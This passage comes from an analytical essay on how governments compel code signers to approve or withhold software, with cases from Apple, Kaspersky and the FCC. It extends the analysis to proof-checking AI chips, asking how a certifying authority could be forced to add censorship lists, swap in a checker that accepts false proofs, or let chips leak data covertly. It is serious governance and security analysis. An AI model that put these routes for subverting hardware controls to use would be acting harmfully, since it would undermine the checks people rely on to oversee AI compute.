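- Parliament should amend definitions including that of systemic weakness, on which the tribunal could then give independent rulings;
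- anti-corruption agencies should be able to use all three instruments.

He left voluntary requests largely unchanged, but recommended a standard form for them. He rejected the government's attempt to separate access from content, reasoning that the digital world needs stronger safeguards than the physical one because a technical change can have wide effects that are hard to predict. iTnews' *Australia's anti-encryption laws need judicial oversight* noted that he had backed a demand industry had made for years. Access Now (2020), a digital rights group that had called the Act an "infamous example" of a law undermining encryption, urged Parliament to adopt his recommendations. Parliament's intelligence committee, which was conducting its own review of the Act, published his report among its inquiry papers.

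Nearly five years later, Parliament had not moved the approval of notices to a tribunal. Under the March 2025 text, agency heads still give assistance notices, and the Attorney-General still gives capability notices with another minister's approval. Part 15 does not provide for an Investigatory Powers Commissioner, and its definition of a systemic weakness still refers to a "whole class of technology". A new tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. The department's annual report, published in 2026, describes the same ministerial process. Parliament has continued to amend the wider Act, and the Federal Register of Legislation's *Telecommunications Act 1997* (1997) entry lists a version dated 27 October 2026.

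Parliament did follow the Monitor's advice on anti-corruption agencies. The March 2025 text of the statute lists the national commission and those of several states among the interception agencies. The annual report for 2024–25 still describes them as excluded, but the statute prevails if the two conflict. So the clearest change since the review has given the powers to more agencies, while the safeguard the Monitor considered most important is still missing.

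### Would a chip authority be a designated provider?

Notices bind only a "designated communications provider", but that term covers far more than telephone and internet companies. It includes anyone who makes or supplies components for customer equipment likely to be used in Australia, corporations that make or supply data processing devices, and corporations that develop, supply or update software that can run on a computer likely to be connected to a telecommunications network. A company that made proof-checking chips for the Australian market, or wrote firmware for them, would almost certainly qualify.

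An authority that only approved other people's specifications would have a better chance of falling outside the Act. It could argue that it made no chips and wrote no software, and that its signature was only an opinion about someone else's work. But Part 15 defines "supply" of software to include granting "rights, privileges or benefits". If a chip will not load a specification without the authority's signature, the authority arguably grants the right to use that specification. If the authority distributed signed specifications or checker updates itself, it would also have trouble denying that it supplied software.

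Running a server would weaken its position further. An "electronic service" includes one that delivers material over a telecommunications network to people with equipment to receive it, and "material" includes data in any form. A server that sent licences to chips would probably qualify, and one Australian end-user would be enough, because Part 15 has no equivalent of Britain's 10,000-person threshold.

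An ordinary website with an Australian reader is also an electronic service, but it would not expose the authority's signing work to a notice, because a notice can demand only acts connected with the activities that make someone a provider. Running a website is unconnected with signing specifications. An authority that wanted to stay outside Part 15 would therefore have to keep its signing separate from any business in chips, software or licences, and let others distribute what it signed.

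An authority that moved abroad would still have the legal duty, because Part 15 applies to foreign companies and its penalties can apply to conduct outside Australia. But a penalty would be hard to collect from an authority with no staff or assets in Australia, and the authority could use the foreign-law defence if its home country prohibited it from complying.

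## How do states make a signer withhold code?

The British and Australian notices exist mainly to get help with surveillance. A government that only wants to keep software away from people has an easier task, because the signer has to do little more than stop approving things. Compelled withholding takes four forms:

- **Refusal.** The signer does not approve a program, so nobody new can install it. Copies already on devices usually keep working.
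- **Revocation.** The signer cancels an approval, and devices stop running or trusting the program once they learn of this.
- **Delay.** The signer holds back an update, so devices go on running the old version, flaws included.
- **Cut-off.** The signer stops updating one group of users, such as those in one country, while everyone else gets new versions.

### Refusal: removals from app stores

In most countries, an iPhone installs ordinary apps only from Apple's App Store. When Apple removes an app from a country's store, it refuses to approve further installations there. States have used different methods to get Apple to remove apps, sometimes without issuing a formal order.

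China used a licensing rule. In January 2017 its industry ministry announced that providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic and can bypass the country's censorship, needed government approval. That summer Apple began removing unlicensed VPN apps from its Chinese store, telling their developers that the apps contained content illegal in China. It later told two US senators that it had removed 674 of them that year. No order naming the individual apps seems to be public. In April 2024, however, Apple said that China's internet regulator had ordered it to remove WhatsApp and Threads on national security grounds.

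In 2021, Russia used a formal demand and threats to make Apple and Google remove an app from the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The app told voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party in their district. A court had declared Navalny's organisations extremist in June, and the communications regulator demanded that both companies remove the app. They held out for weeks but gave in on 17 September, the first morning of a three-day parliamentary election, so the removal needed to last only three days to serve its purpose. People familiar with Google's decision told reporters that officials had threatened to prosecute its employees in Russia.

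British sanctions led Apple to remove the apps of VK, Russia's largest social network, from its stores in every country in September 2022. Apple said that people under the sanctions owned or controlled the developer. Sanctions lists name people and companies rather than apps, so Apple had to work out for itself which apps the law covered. Installed copies kept working, and Apple let VK back into its stores a few weeks later.

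The best-known removal in the United States followed no formal order, as far as the public record shows. The app, ICEBlock, let iPhone users report where they had seen Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents. On 2 October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that her department had contacted Apple "demanding they remove" the app and that Apple had done so. According to Fortune (2025), Apple emailed the developer, Joshua Aaron, that it would block further downloads because information from law enforcement showed that the app broke Apple's rules.

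More than a million people had ICEBlock by then, and MacRumors (2025) reported that they could go on using it. But Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, expected the removal to eventually end the service, because users could not update the app or move it to a new phone. Tsai compared the case with HKmap.live, an app that showed where police were during the Hong Kong protests. Apple removed it in 2019 after Chinese state media criticized it, again without any known order. HKmap.live users could still open its website, but ICEBlock had no website or Android version.

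Whether Bondi's demand was lawful depends on how Apple could reasonably have understood it. According to an analysis of Aaron's lawsuit by AEI, a think tank, the Supreme Court has held that officials may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it with government action to suppress others' speech. Aaron's *Amended Complaint* (2026) treats Bondi's announcement as an admission of coercion. The government answers that no official's statement amounted to a threat, and that Apple had its own reasons for removing the app. Apple's explanation helps both sides. Sellers (2026), in *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety*, reports that the company cited concerns about agents' safety, including the administration's concerns, after a shooting at an ICE office in Dallas killed two detainees. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi* shows no ruling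 on the government's motion to dismiss by 16 November 2026.

Another developer, Mark Hodges, has done better in court. He made Eyes Up, an archive of videos of ICE operations that does not show agents' live locations. Apple removed it in the same week as ICEBlock, citing a rule against "mean-spirited content". In April 2026 a federal judge in Illinois found that officials' "thinly veiled threats" had probably violated the First Amendment. According to extracts from the opinion in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the judge relied on an earlier case in which an official had no power to punish the companies, but had made demands rather than requests and had hinted that they might be criminal accomplices.

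The government settled in November. The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) reports that the injunction is now permanent and that officials must tell Apple and Meta about it. The injunction restrains only the government, so Apple can still keep Eyes Up out of its store. Hodges's app remained available in the meantime through Google Play and his own website.

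### Revocation: cancelling an approval

Copies of ICEBlock and VK already on people's phones kept running, but Apple can also make phones reject an app they previously accepted. In January 2019 it cancelled a certificate that Facebook used to distribute apps to its staff, because Facebook had also used it to distribute a data-gathering app to the public. Facebook's internal apps stopped opening on employees' iPhones. No government was involved, but a government could ask for the same treatment of any app whose approval Apple can cancel, and users would lose the app with little or no warning.

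State-driven revocation is easier to find among website certificates, which companies sign to confirm that a site is genuine and browsers check. After Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022, foreign certificate companies stopped serving many Russian sites because they could not safely do business with sanctioned customers. The certificates expired without any official having to list them. Browsers warn visitors away from sites with expired or revoked certificates, so this affected ordinary customers of banks and other services. Russia's government responded by setting up its own certificate authority, which the main Western browsers did not trust.

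### Delay: holding back an update

Governments sometimes have good reasons to ask a signer to delay an update. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, and made false certificates for Google and other sites. Microsoft prepared a Windows update that would stop computers trusting DigiNotar. Dutch government websites depended on the same company, so officials asked Microsoft to hold the update back in the Netherlands for about a week while they replaced their certificates. Microsoft agreed voluntarily. The delay kept public services running but meant that Dutch users were protected later.

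One country's demands can also delay updates for users in other countries. In April 2018 a Moscow court banned the messaging app Telegram for refusing to give the security service its users' encryption keys, and the regulator told Apple to remove it. Apple left Telegram in its store, but some six weeks later Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, publicly complained that Apple had stopped approving the app's updates for users everywhere. Apple approved an update the next day.

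Britain has the clearest legal basis for ordering a delay. The UK Parliament's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* lets the Home Secretary require an operator that has already helped under the surveillance laws to give her reasonable notice before making certain changes. She must consult the operator first, but the provision does not require a Judicial Commissioner's approval. The operator must keep the requirement secret, and the Home Secretary can enforce it in court.

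The same Act introduced the freeze, which bars operators that ask for a review of a technical capability notice from making any "relevant change" to the services the notice covers. A relevant change is one that would reduce the operator's ability to help with warrants, authorisations or notices. Neither power took effect immediately. Ministers consulted on the regulations needed to implement the Act, and the Home Office's *Implementation of the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* says they changed the draft regulations and codes of practice in response.

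Suppose that a storage company that has helped with warrants plans to encrypt all its customers' photos so that it can no longer read them. The two powers could work together like this:

1. The company has to tell the Home Secretary about the plan months before launch. She cannot forbid it at this stage.
2. She gives the company a technical capability notice, with a commissioner's approval, requiring it to stay able to decrypt photos.
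3. The company has 28 days to ask for a review. If it does, it need not carry out the notice yet, but it may not launch the encryption either.
4. If she confirms the notice after the review, the notice itself keeps the encryption from launching.

The customers' phones would carry on exactly as before, and the customers would not know that they had missed anything.

In a policy paper on the UK government's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill*, ministers argued that the freeze was necessary because a company could otherwise use the review period to destroy access the police already had, perhaps irreversibly. That would leave a gap in police evidence even if the company lost the review. The companion paper on notification says that advance warning gives agencies time to adapt but gives ministers no power to "delay, prevent, or in any way alter" a company's plans.

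techUK, a trade association for technology companies, objected that the two powers together could give the government a de facto veto over product changes, indefinitely and worldwide. It warned that companies might be less willing to launch services in Britain. Privacy International's *PI's Response to the UK Government's Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill* made a similar complaint, that ministers could use notification to keep companies from adding important privacy and security measures.

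The ministers are right that notification alone blocks nothing, but techUK is right about the combination, though "indefinitely" somewhat overstates how long the freeze can last. Regulations set the length of the review, which can be extended only if both the company and a commissioner agree. But the Home Secretary can extend the time for her own final decision if she considers the circumstances exceptional, and the Act itself sets no limit on that extension.

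The government promises in both papers never to stop a security patch. Both papers use the National Cyber Security Centre's definition, under which a patch "fixes a defect" and leaves the software's intended functions unchanged. That protects most repairs, but not adding stronger encryption to a service that works as designed. The promise is also missing from the Act's definition of a relevant change, which depends only on how the change affects the company's ability to help. If that help relied on a defect, fixing the defect would be a relevant change. Australian law is firmer because it forbids notices that would stop a company fixing a systemic weakness.

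### Cut-off: Kaspersky

The United States used trade powers to stop Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from sending updates to customers anywhere in the country. In June 2024 the Commerce Department published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) under Executive Order 13873, a presidential order on the security of the technology supply chain. The determination banned new sales from 20 July 2024 and updates to existing American customers, including the descriptions of new viruses that antivirus software needs, from 29 September 2024.

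The Bureau of Industry and Security told users they would face no legal penalty for keeping Kaspersky's software but would assume all the cybersecurity risks of doing so. An antivirus program still runs without updates, but it recognises a shrinking share of current threats. Shortly before the deadline, Kaspersky used its remaining access to replace its program with another company's product, UltraAV, on many American Windows computers. Some owners said nobody had warned them.

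The US government cut off Kaspersky's updates partly because the bureau feared that Moscow could make the company install malicious software on American computers or deny updates to selected customers.

### Cut-off: foreign-made routers and drones

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Products on the list cannot get the authorisation that most electronics need for sale in the US. The FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components in December 2025, and all foreign-made consumer routers on 23 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), the ban as written applies to every country, but people in the industry widely understand it to be aimed at China.

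Models that the FCC authorised before their listing remain legal to sell and use, but their makers generally may not change them, even by updating the firmware. The listings would therefore have stopped software updates for devices already in people's homes, so the FCC's engineering office issued temporary waivers alongside the rules. The waivers allow updates that protect consumers until around the end of 2026 for drones and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026), until 1 March 2027 for routers. After that, a device would need an individual "Conditional Approval".

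Industry groups objected, and on 8 May 2026 the office relented. Tom's Hardware reports that makers of already authorised drones and routers may issue updates for them until at least 1 January 2029. CE Pro's *FCC Extends Software Update Cutoff on Foreign-Made Routers Until 2029* (2026) says the office's main reason was the danger of leaving unsupported hardware in use. A router with a known, unpatched vulnerability endangers other people as well as its owner, because attackers use hijacked routers to hide attacks on third parties.

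As of late 2026, these devices still get updates only because of a waiver. If nobody renews it, the makers will have to stop in 2029, even if no official issues a new order. Routers would still accept correctly signed updates, but their makers would have no legal right to send them.

### Why withholding is easier to compel than approval

Apple's best argument in the San Bernardino case was that the FBI wanted it to build something. By contrast, removing an app takes almost no work, and an order to stop sending updates requires less work than the company was already doing. A signer would have very little basis for calling such an order forced labour.

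Governments also have far more laws they can use to make a signer withhold code than to make one sign it. Prosecutors had to rely on a broad reading of the All Writs Act of 1789 to seek one signature from Apple, whereas the withholding cases rest on sanctions, import controls, licensing rules and product authorisation, which states routinely apply to ordinary goods. European sanctions cut several Russian banks off from the payment network SWIFT in much the same way. Courts tend to defer to governments on such matters. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, which barred app stores from distributing the app or its updates.

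The signer often has little reason to fight. Apple lost very little by removing ICEBlock, and Aaron had to sue, though he had never received an order. The government could then argue that he had not shown who caused his loss. A company can also cite its own rules, as Apple did, which makes a removal under pressure hard to tell from an ordinary business decision. A secretly compelled signature, by contrast, produces a file that somebody might find and examine.

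In American courts, a developer whose code is withheld may have a stronger free speech claim than a signer forced to approve code, whose own claim remains untested. The Eyes Up ruling treats government pressure to remove a lawful app as a probable First Amendment violation. That helps developers whose apps carry speech and who can prove a threat, but it would do little for a router maker whose firmware nobody regards as expression.

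Making a signer withhold code also gives a government less than making it approve code, because withholding cannot open a phone or read a message. Its effect depends on how completely one signer controls the device. Eyes Up remained available through Google and the web, while ICEBlock was available only through Apple. Requiring several signatures doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a state may be able to block an update by stopping only a few of the signers.

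## Could a state force a proof-checking authority to approve surveillance or censorship?

An iPhone runs any firmware that carries Apple's signature, so a court that could make Apple sign could decide what iPhones run. Proof-checking hardware would also require a proof that each program meets its specification, and a court order can't produce a proof of a false statement. But people would still choose the specifications. A state that could command those people would find surveillance harder to impose than on an iPhone, at least if the chip were well designed, but it would find censorship fairly easy.

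### Why an order to sign weakened code would fail

Call the program *p* and the specification *S*. The hardware applies one test:

    run p only if Check(S, p, proof) = yes

A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of something false. With a sound checker, every program that runs meets *S*, no matter who wrote or ordered it.

Suppose Farook's phone had worked this way, and *S* had required it to erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. GovtOS was meant to switch off the erasure, so it could not have met *S*. No valid proof would have existed, and Apple's signature could not have replaced one. Apple would also have had a simpler answer to the judge, because genuine inability to comply with an order is a defence to civil contempt in US courts.

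The protection covers only what *S* rules out. GovtOS could have passed the kind of test that Linux applies, because a program can let police guess passcodes indefinitely without containing any memory errors. The hardware can reject spyware only if someone has written a rule that spyware breaks.

### What the state could change instead

A state that understood the design would leave the program alone and try to change whatever judges it:

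1. The specification. The authority signs a new version of *S* that the state's program does meet.
2. The checker. The authority signs an "improved" checker that accepts one particular kind of false proof. *S* stays the same, so anyone who reads it will think that the protection still holds.
3. The update rule. The authority signs a change that lets a ministry approve specifications by itself. The ministry then needs no further help, much as if it had taken the signing key.

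Changing the checker would be the most deceptive of these, but experts might catch it, because a checker is a small program that they can study and even prove correct. They could still mistake a deliberate flaw for an accident, since ordinary bugs let a forged proof through the old Linux checker. If a state found such a bug first, it would only have to make the authority withhold the fix.

A bad specification is harder to fault on technical grounds, because it can be free of errors and still do exactly what the ministry wants. It may also take very little work to write. Wang and colleagues deliberately separate the rules from the code, so that officials and legal experts can write rules in something close to ordinary language, without engineers. This makes the rules easier to keep up to date, but an authority that only had to sign a new paragraph could hardly use Apple's best argument, which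 was that GovtOS would burden the company by taking its engineers weeks of work.

Whether British or Australian law could apply to the authority depends largely on what the authority does besides signing. The question would not arise if a government agency held the key.

### A list of forbidden prompts

Imagine a data centre whose AI chips run a chatbot. Under *S*, the program may send a customer's prompts, and the answers to them, only to that customer. A ministry has drawn up a list of prompts about a banned protest. It could ask the authority for any of these amendments:

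- A condition: the program must meet *S* **and** refuse every prompt on the list.
- An exception: the program must meet *S* **or** carry the ministry's signature.
- A reporting duty: the program must meet *S*, except that it must send every listed prompt to the ministry.

Each amendment would let different programs run:

| Specification | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot that refuses listed prompts | Chatbot that copies listed prompts to the ministry | Spyware that copies everything, with the ministry's signature |
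|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S* unchanged | Runs | Runs | Blocked | Blocked |
| With the condition | Blocked | Runs | Blocked | Blocked |
| With the exception | Runs | Runs | Blocked | Runs |
| With the reporting duty | Blocked | Blocked | Runs | Blocked |

Adding a condition that every proof must meet can only shrink the set of programs that run, which is what a censor wants. An exception that accepts a ministry's signature as a complete proof can only enlarge that set, and it brings back the whole problem of compelled signatures. A reporting duty makes surveillance a requirement, so it admits some programs and blocks others, such as a chatbot that keeps its customers' secrets.

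The chatbot's developers could meet the condition quickly by putting a filter in front of the model:

    if the prompt is on the list, return a refusal
    otherwise, return the model's answer

The proof would also be short. The first line returns a refusal for any listed prompt, so the prompt never reaches the neural network and nobody has to prove anything about the network. A rule such as "do not help anyone to build a weapon" is far harder to state precisely, let alone prove. Proof-checking hardware could therefore enforce a censor's list long before it could enforce many of the safety rules its designers have in mind.

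Customers could get around an exact list by rewording their questions. The ministry might then replace the list with a classifier, a model trained to recognise the forbidden subject, and have the authority require every program to refuse whatever the classifier flags. Proving compliance would still be easy, since a program only has to run the classifier and refuse what it flags. But someone reading the specification could no longer tell what it bans, because the ban would be encoded in the classifier's millions of numbers.

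The ministry could also add new entries without returning to the authority each time. If the specification refers to "the list that the ministry most recently signed", the authority needs to approve the arrangement only once.

A customer who gets a refusal at least knows that something is wrong. Wang and colleagues' enforcement module can instead replace a forbidden command with a permitted one. If an AI driver turns the steering wheel too far, the module substitutes the largest safe angle. That makes sense in a car, but a chatbot specification could similarly require the module to replace the model's answer with an approved one, and the customer might never notice.

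### Letting specifications only get stricter

One possible defence is for the hardware to accept a new specification only if it is at least as strict as the old one. The same checker could enforce this. Along with the new specification, *S′*, the authority would have to supply a proof that every program meeting *S′* also meets *S*:

    accept S′ only if Check(S′ implies S, proof) = yes

This would block the ministry's exception, because the signed spyware meets *S′* but not *S*, and it would block the reporting duty for the same reason. It would not block the condition, because any program that meets *S* and also refuses the listed prompts still meets *S*, and the proof takes one line.

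For censorship, a rule that chips accept only stricter specifications is worse than no rule. Removing a condition makes a specification looser, so nobody could remove a censorship list once it was added. If voters elected a government that wanted to lift the ban, the chips would reject the repeal. The rule would even accept a specification that no program can meet, since nothing is stricter, and every chip would then stop working.

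The defence against surveillance also works only if the original specification, *S*, already guaranteed confidentiality before the ministry made its demand. If *S* covered only memory errors, a duty to copy prompts to the ministry would simply add a condition, and the hardware would accept it as a tightening.

Aarne and Petrie consider the opposite rule, under which restrictions may only become looser. A designer could achieve much the same by never forcing anyone to update, since owners would install only the updates that gave them more freedom. Nobody could then impose a list on chips already sold, but nobody could make owners install a security repair, or add a restriction after discovering a new danger. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such a rule might suit a world recovering from a serious AI accident, where chips would begin with very tight limits and regulators would gradually permit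 more. The rule would also allow the ministry's exception, because that exception loosens a restriction. A chip owner could decline it, but the chatbot's customers couldn't, because they don't own the chips.

### A fixed rule against leaking user data

A more promising defence against surveillance is a rule that no update can remove. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer's 1982 definition of noninterference provides a precise way to write one. For the chatbot, the rule would be that if the program runs twice and only one customer's private data differs between the runs, everyone except the people that customer has chosen must receive exactly the same output both times.

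A chatbot that reports listed prompts fails this test, because the ministry receives a message in one run and not in the other. The hardware would accept a new specification only with a proof that it implies the fixed rule, *F*. It would therefore reject both the exception and the reporting duty, whoever signed them.

The rule would miss several things:

- Refusals. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the protest sends the ministry nothing, so it passes.
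- Recipients the customer has accepted. If the company running the chatbot is entitled to see the prompts, the state can order the company to keep copies outside the chip, just as it can get a warrant for the iCloud data that Apple is able to read.
- Records that stay put. In one of the options that Petrie and Aarne describe for flexHEG, the proposed processor that would check how an AI chip is used, the chip keeps logs locally and releases them only after an incident, like an aircraft's black box. A rule about outgoing messages would permit the logs, and police could seize the machine later.
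- Weak encryption. An encrypted message looks different if its contents change, so a practical rule has to allow differences hidden by an approved method of encryption. A program that used a flawed method would then leak data and still have a valid proof. Aarne and Petrie note that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards.
- Anything the mathematical model leaves out. A proof about a program doesn't cover the time it takes, the power it draws or what the surrounding hardware transmits.

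Data leaks could matter a good deal for chips that need licences. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security blocks that stop a chip without a current licence. The chip sends out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which the licence must match. The paper concedes that operators might worry about data escaping this way. Ten kilobytes has room for roughly 1,600 words of English, and because encrypted text is indistinguishable from random numbers, a customer would have to trust that the hardware wasn't sending hidden data.

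Stopping censorship takes a promise in the other direction, that certain programs will always run. Aarne and Petrie call this a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. If *B* stands for the baseline, a device that offered both protections would accept *S′* only if

    B implies S′    and    S′ implies F

Programs that met *B* would always be allowed to run, and programs that broke *F* would never be. The authority, and anyone able to command it, could therefore change the permissions only of programs that met *F* but not *B*.

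Aarne and Petrie's baseline would allow any computation on a small enough group of chips, including programs that leak their users' data. This contradicts *F*, so a designer would have to limit the baseline to small programs that keep their users' data secret, or give up *F* for small machines.

Either way, the baseline would protect small models, but a ministry could still censor the large chatbots most people use, which run on big clusters. Petrie and Aarne add that nobody could fix a security flaw in a permanent baseline without the users' cooperation.

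### What the designers propose

Tegmark and Omohundro would put limits like these in meta-contracts, the hardware rules that govern how people change other rules. They write that the highest-level meta-contract might encode basic human values that all contracts must satisfy. They also want to guarantee "which information is revealed under which circumstances", which would include a rule against leaks. To do this, they would combine proofs about programs with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

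A meta-contract that required obedience to local law, another of their examples, would be a poor defence against the state that makes the law. If a country required every chatbot to report certain prompts, the meta-contract would reject specifications that kept those prompts private. A requirement to respect basic human values might help, but somebody would have to write those values as formal statements, and a government would want a say in the wording.

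Even an apparently harmless safety rule could help a censor. Tegmark and Omohundro want to require proof that a participant is human, to stop armies of bots from manipulating the media. Whoever issued that proof could decide who was allowed to speak.

They do recognise that governance is unfinished, and list it among the problems they invite readers to solve. They warn there about a company that builds superintelligence and captures its government, but they give no similar warning about a government capturing the authority.

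David Dalrymple, who devised the original flexHEG concept, addressed state abuse more directly. An appendix to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes his vision. Each chip would independently enforce an open set of internationally agreed rules. It would never report to anybody, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The rules would also restrict future rules, so that no later update could make chips report on their users.

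Dalrymple is one of the report's four authors, and the report concludes that key parts of this vision are probably infeasible, at least in the first versions. It gives these reasons:

- A chip can't see intentions. A search for holes in a computer system looks the same whether the person wants to repair them or exploit them. Many safety properties of advanced AI are also too vague for a chip to check automatically against a determined opponent. If the chip can't settle the matter, people have to, and they need information from it.
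- Nobody could justify complete trust in a new technology. Early chips would need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations.
- States might see binding international rules as an intrusion on their sovereignty. Such rules could also prove less stable than an agreement that relied on checking.
- Restricting future rules would take a formal language in which designers could define a "backdoor" or "phoning home". The language would have to be rich enough for rules that nobody has thought of yet and simple enough to reason about. A bottom layer of firmware that nobody could update would enforce the restrictions, so it would have to be correct from the start.
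- Even if all this worked, the people with power over the rules might not agree to tie their own hands.

The engineering obstacles look smaller now than they did in April 2025. Keel, the Linux checker with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and Hickey's five-week project both suggest that getting a small permanent layer right is becoming easier. Noninterference also gives designers a starting point for defining "phoning home". Better proofs don't help with the other objections, because they can't reveal a user's intentions or make a government accept limits on itself. If the worry is compulsion, the government's consent matters most. Aarne and Petrie give an example of a rule that people would want but might never manage to formalise, which is that future rules should not favour or harm particular states.

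Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to preserve the spirit of Dalrymple's idea is to use the chips for verification only, without forced updates. A chip would produce certificates about its use but would not block anything, and its owner could decline to share them. According to the report, this would give states no new coercive power.

That seems too optimistic. The report's example of a certificate that protects privacy shows that a set of chips has always complied with some ruleset. If the ruleset were the ministry's list, the certificate would show that the chips had never answered a forbidden prompt. A state could require cloud companies to supply such certificates as a condition of doing business, and treat a missing one as an admission. It can already demand written assurances, but companies can lie in them, so the chips would make its existing power much more effective.

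Aarne and Petrie also propose confining enforcement to specialised AI chips, keeping it off personal devices, and writing protections into national law or even constitutions. Confining enforcement to AI chips would keep censorship off people's phones but not out of chatbots, which run on the chips they want to govern. Petrie and colleagues' more general defence is that governments will adopt proposals like theirs only if they come to think AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that such governments would impose some kind of oversight anyway, probably a more intrusive kind. This is a reasonable argument for preferring flexHEG to worse systems, but it doesn't make flexHEG hard to abuse.

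Some advocates of hardware controls want rules that officials can change quickly, which is in tension with any permanent limit on those rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes tamper-proof caps on the computation a chip may perform, and recommends letting regulators revise the caps quickly because AI training keeps getting more efficient. It cites the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its thresholds without full approval from the Parliament. Fast revision makes sense for a threshold that technical progress will soon make obsolete, but if the same procedure could also add conditions about content, officials could easily use it for censorship.

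### Conditions that governments already attach

China already makes developers of AI services pass content tests. Since August 2023 its rules have required generative AI offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must go through a security assessment. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a document on how to test them. The document lists 31 kinds of risk, including inciting people to subvert state power and damaging the country's image. The test draws on a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Testers judge the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% must be acceptable.

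Two more question banks are used to test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer, so a developer can't pass by making the chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025.

These tests are conditions of the "*S* and refuse" kind, though testers check them on a sample of prompts, while a proof would cover every prompt. They show that a large state will include political requirements in its approval of AI systems and state them in numerical terms that engineers can work to.

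Chinese developers comply with the state's censorship rules, but users can sometimes get around them. In January 2025 people noticed that the chatbot made by the Chinese company DeepSeek would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. But DeepSeek had published the underlying model, and the following month the American company Perplexity released a retrained version that answered such questions. If the world's AI chips ran only models that met the Chinese specification, nobody could have used Perplexity's version on them.

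The United States has attached conditions to chips themselves. Petrie and colleagues cite its January 2025 export rule, which would have made certain companies building data centres abroad meet detailed security requirements. They suggest that such rules could also create demand for location checks and tamper protection. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. The same month, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. As introduced, the bill gave the department 180 days to require that exported advanced chips have a way to verify their location, and it required exporters to report diverted chips. The bill aimed to stop smuggling to China and did not mention prompts, but it would have had Congress decide what a chip must reveal about its owner.

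China's government reacted to proposals like this before any became law. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features but published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and argued in a blog post that building kill switches into them would help hackers and hostile actors. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional monitoring software for data-centre operators and repeated its denial.

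The denial is hard for outsiders to check, partly because ordinary engineering features resemble surveillance features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for operations, memory use, bandwidth and power. Engineers use these for debugging, but a government could add logic to them to enforce licence limits. Ansari judges that most hardware enforcement still needs research, and the possibility of such a use is not evidence that the H20 contains a hidden system.

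Foreign buyers would have the same distrust of a certifying authority, even without proof of interference, because they would know that its home government could order it to change a specification. Publishing the specification would help, but buyers would also have to believe that the chips in their data centres matched it. According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, outsiders can trust such chips only after a detailed investigation of how the maker designed them, manufactured them and loaded their keys.

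### Anderson's warning from 2003

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, saw a similar danger in "trusted computing", a plan by Microsoft, Intel and other companies for PCs that could prove to outsiders which software they were running. Film studios, for example, could send films only to players that prevented copying. In *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) pointed out that companies could use the system to distribute blacklists of pirated files, and that a program could use a blacklist to screen files by any criterion.

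He expected political censorship to arrive in stages. The police would first get an order against something almost everybody wanted to suppress, such as an image of child abuse or a manual for sabotaging railway signals. Somebody suing for libel or copyright infringement would then get an order against a document. Eventually a dictator's secret police could punish a dissident by deleting everything she had ever written on the system, including her tax return. He wrote that "the trickle will become a flood" as lawyers and judges came to understand what was possible.

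*tcpa rebuttal*, a reply to Anderson, compares trusted computing to encryption, which can be used for good or bad. It argues that he wrongly lumped the technology together with copy protection and ignored benefits such as safer storage for people's own keys and files. That is a fair defence of the chip, but it doesn't address who would control the blacklist. Anderson's central question in *Cryptography and Competition Policy* was who controls a computer when its owner no longer does. The early specification seemed to give control to an industry body that would certify hardware and software. Microsoft later said that the makers of each application would decide for themselves what to accept. Anderson wrote that control had only "moved upwards in the stack". Proof-checking hardware would move it again, from the people who sign programs to the people who sign specifications.

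The flood hasn't reached ordinary PCs in the form he described. Most now contain a descendant of the chip he wrote about, but they don't generally delete documents on a court's orders. Smaller versions of his prediction have come true on devices that one company controls. In July 2009 Amazon discovered that a publisher had sold Kindle editions of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* without the rights, and it deleted the books from customers' devices. Amazon apologised, and in settling a lawsuit it promised not to repeat the deletions, with exceptions that included an order from a court or regulator.

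Apple came close to Anderson's first stage in August 2021, when it announced that iPhones would compare photos on their way to iCloud with a list of known images of child abuse. Critics objected that governments would demand that Apple add other material to the list. Apple promised to refuse, but dropped the plan in December 2022. In 2023 Erik Neuenschwander, the engineer who had given sworn evidence about GovtOS in 2016, defended that decision in a letter to a campaign group, arguing that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

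## Can public logs and outside witnesses expose a secretly compelled signature?

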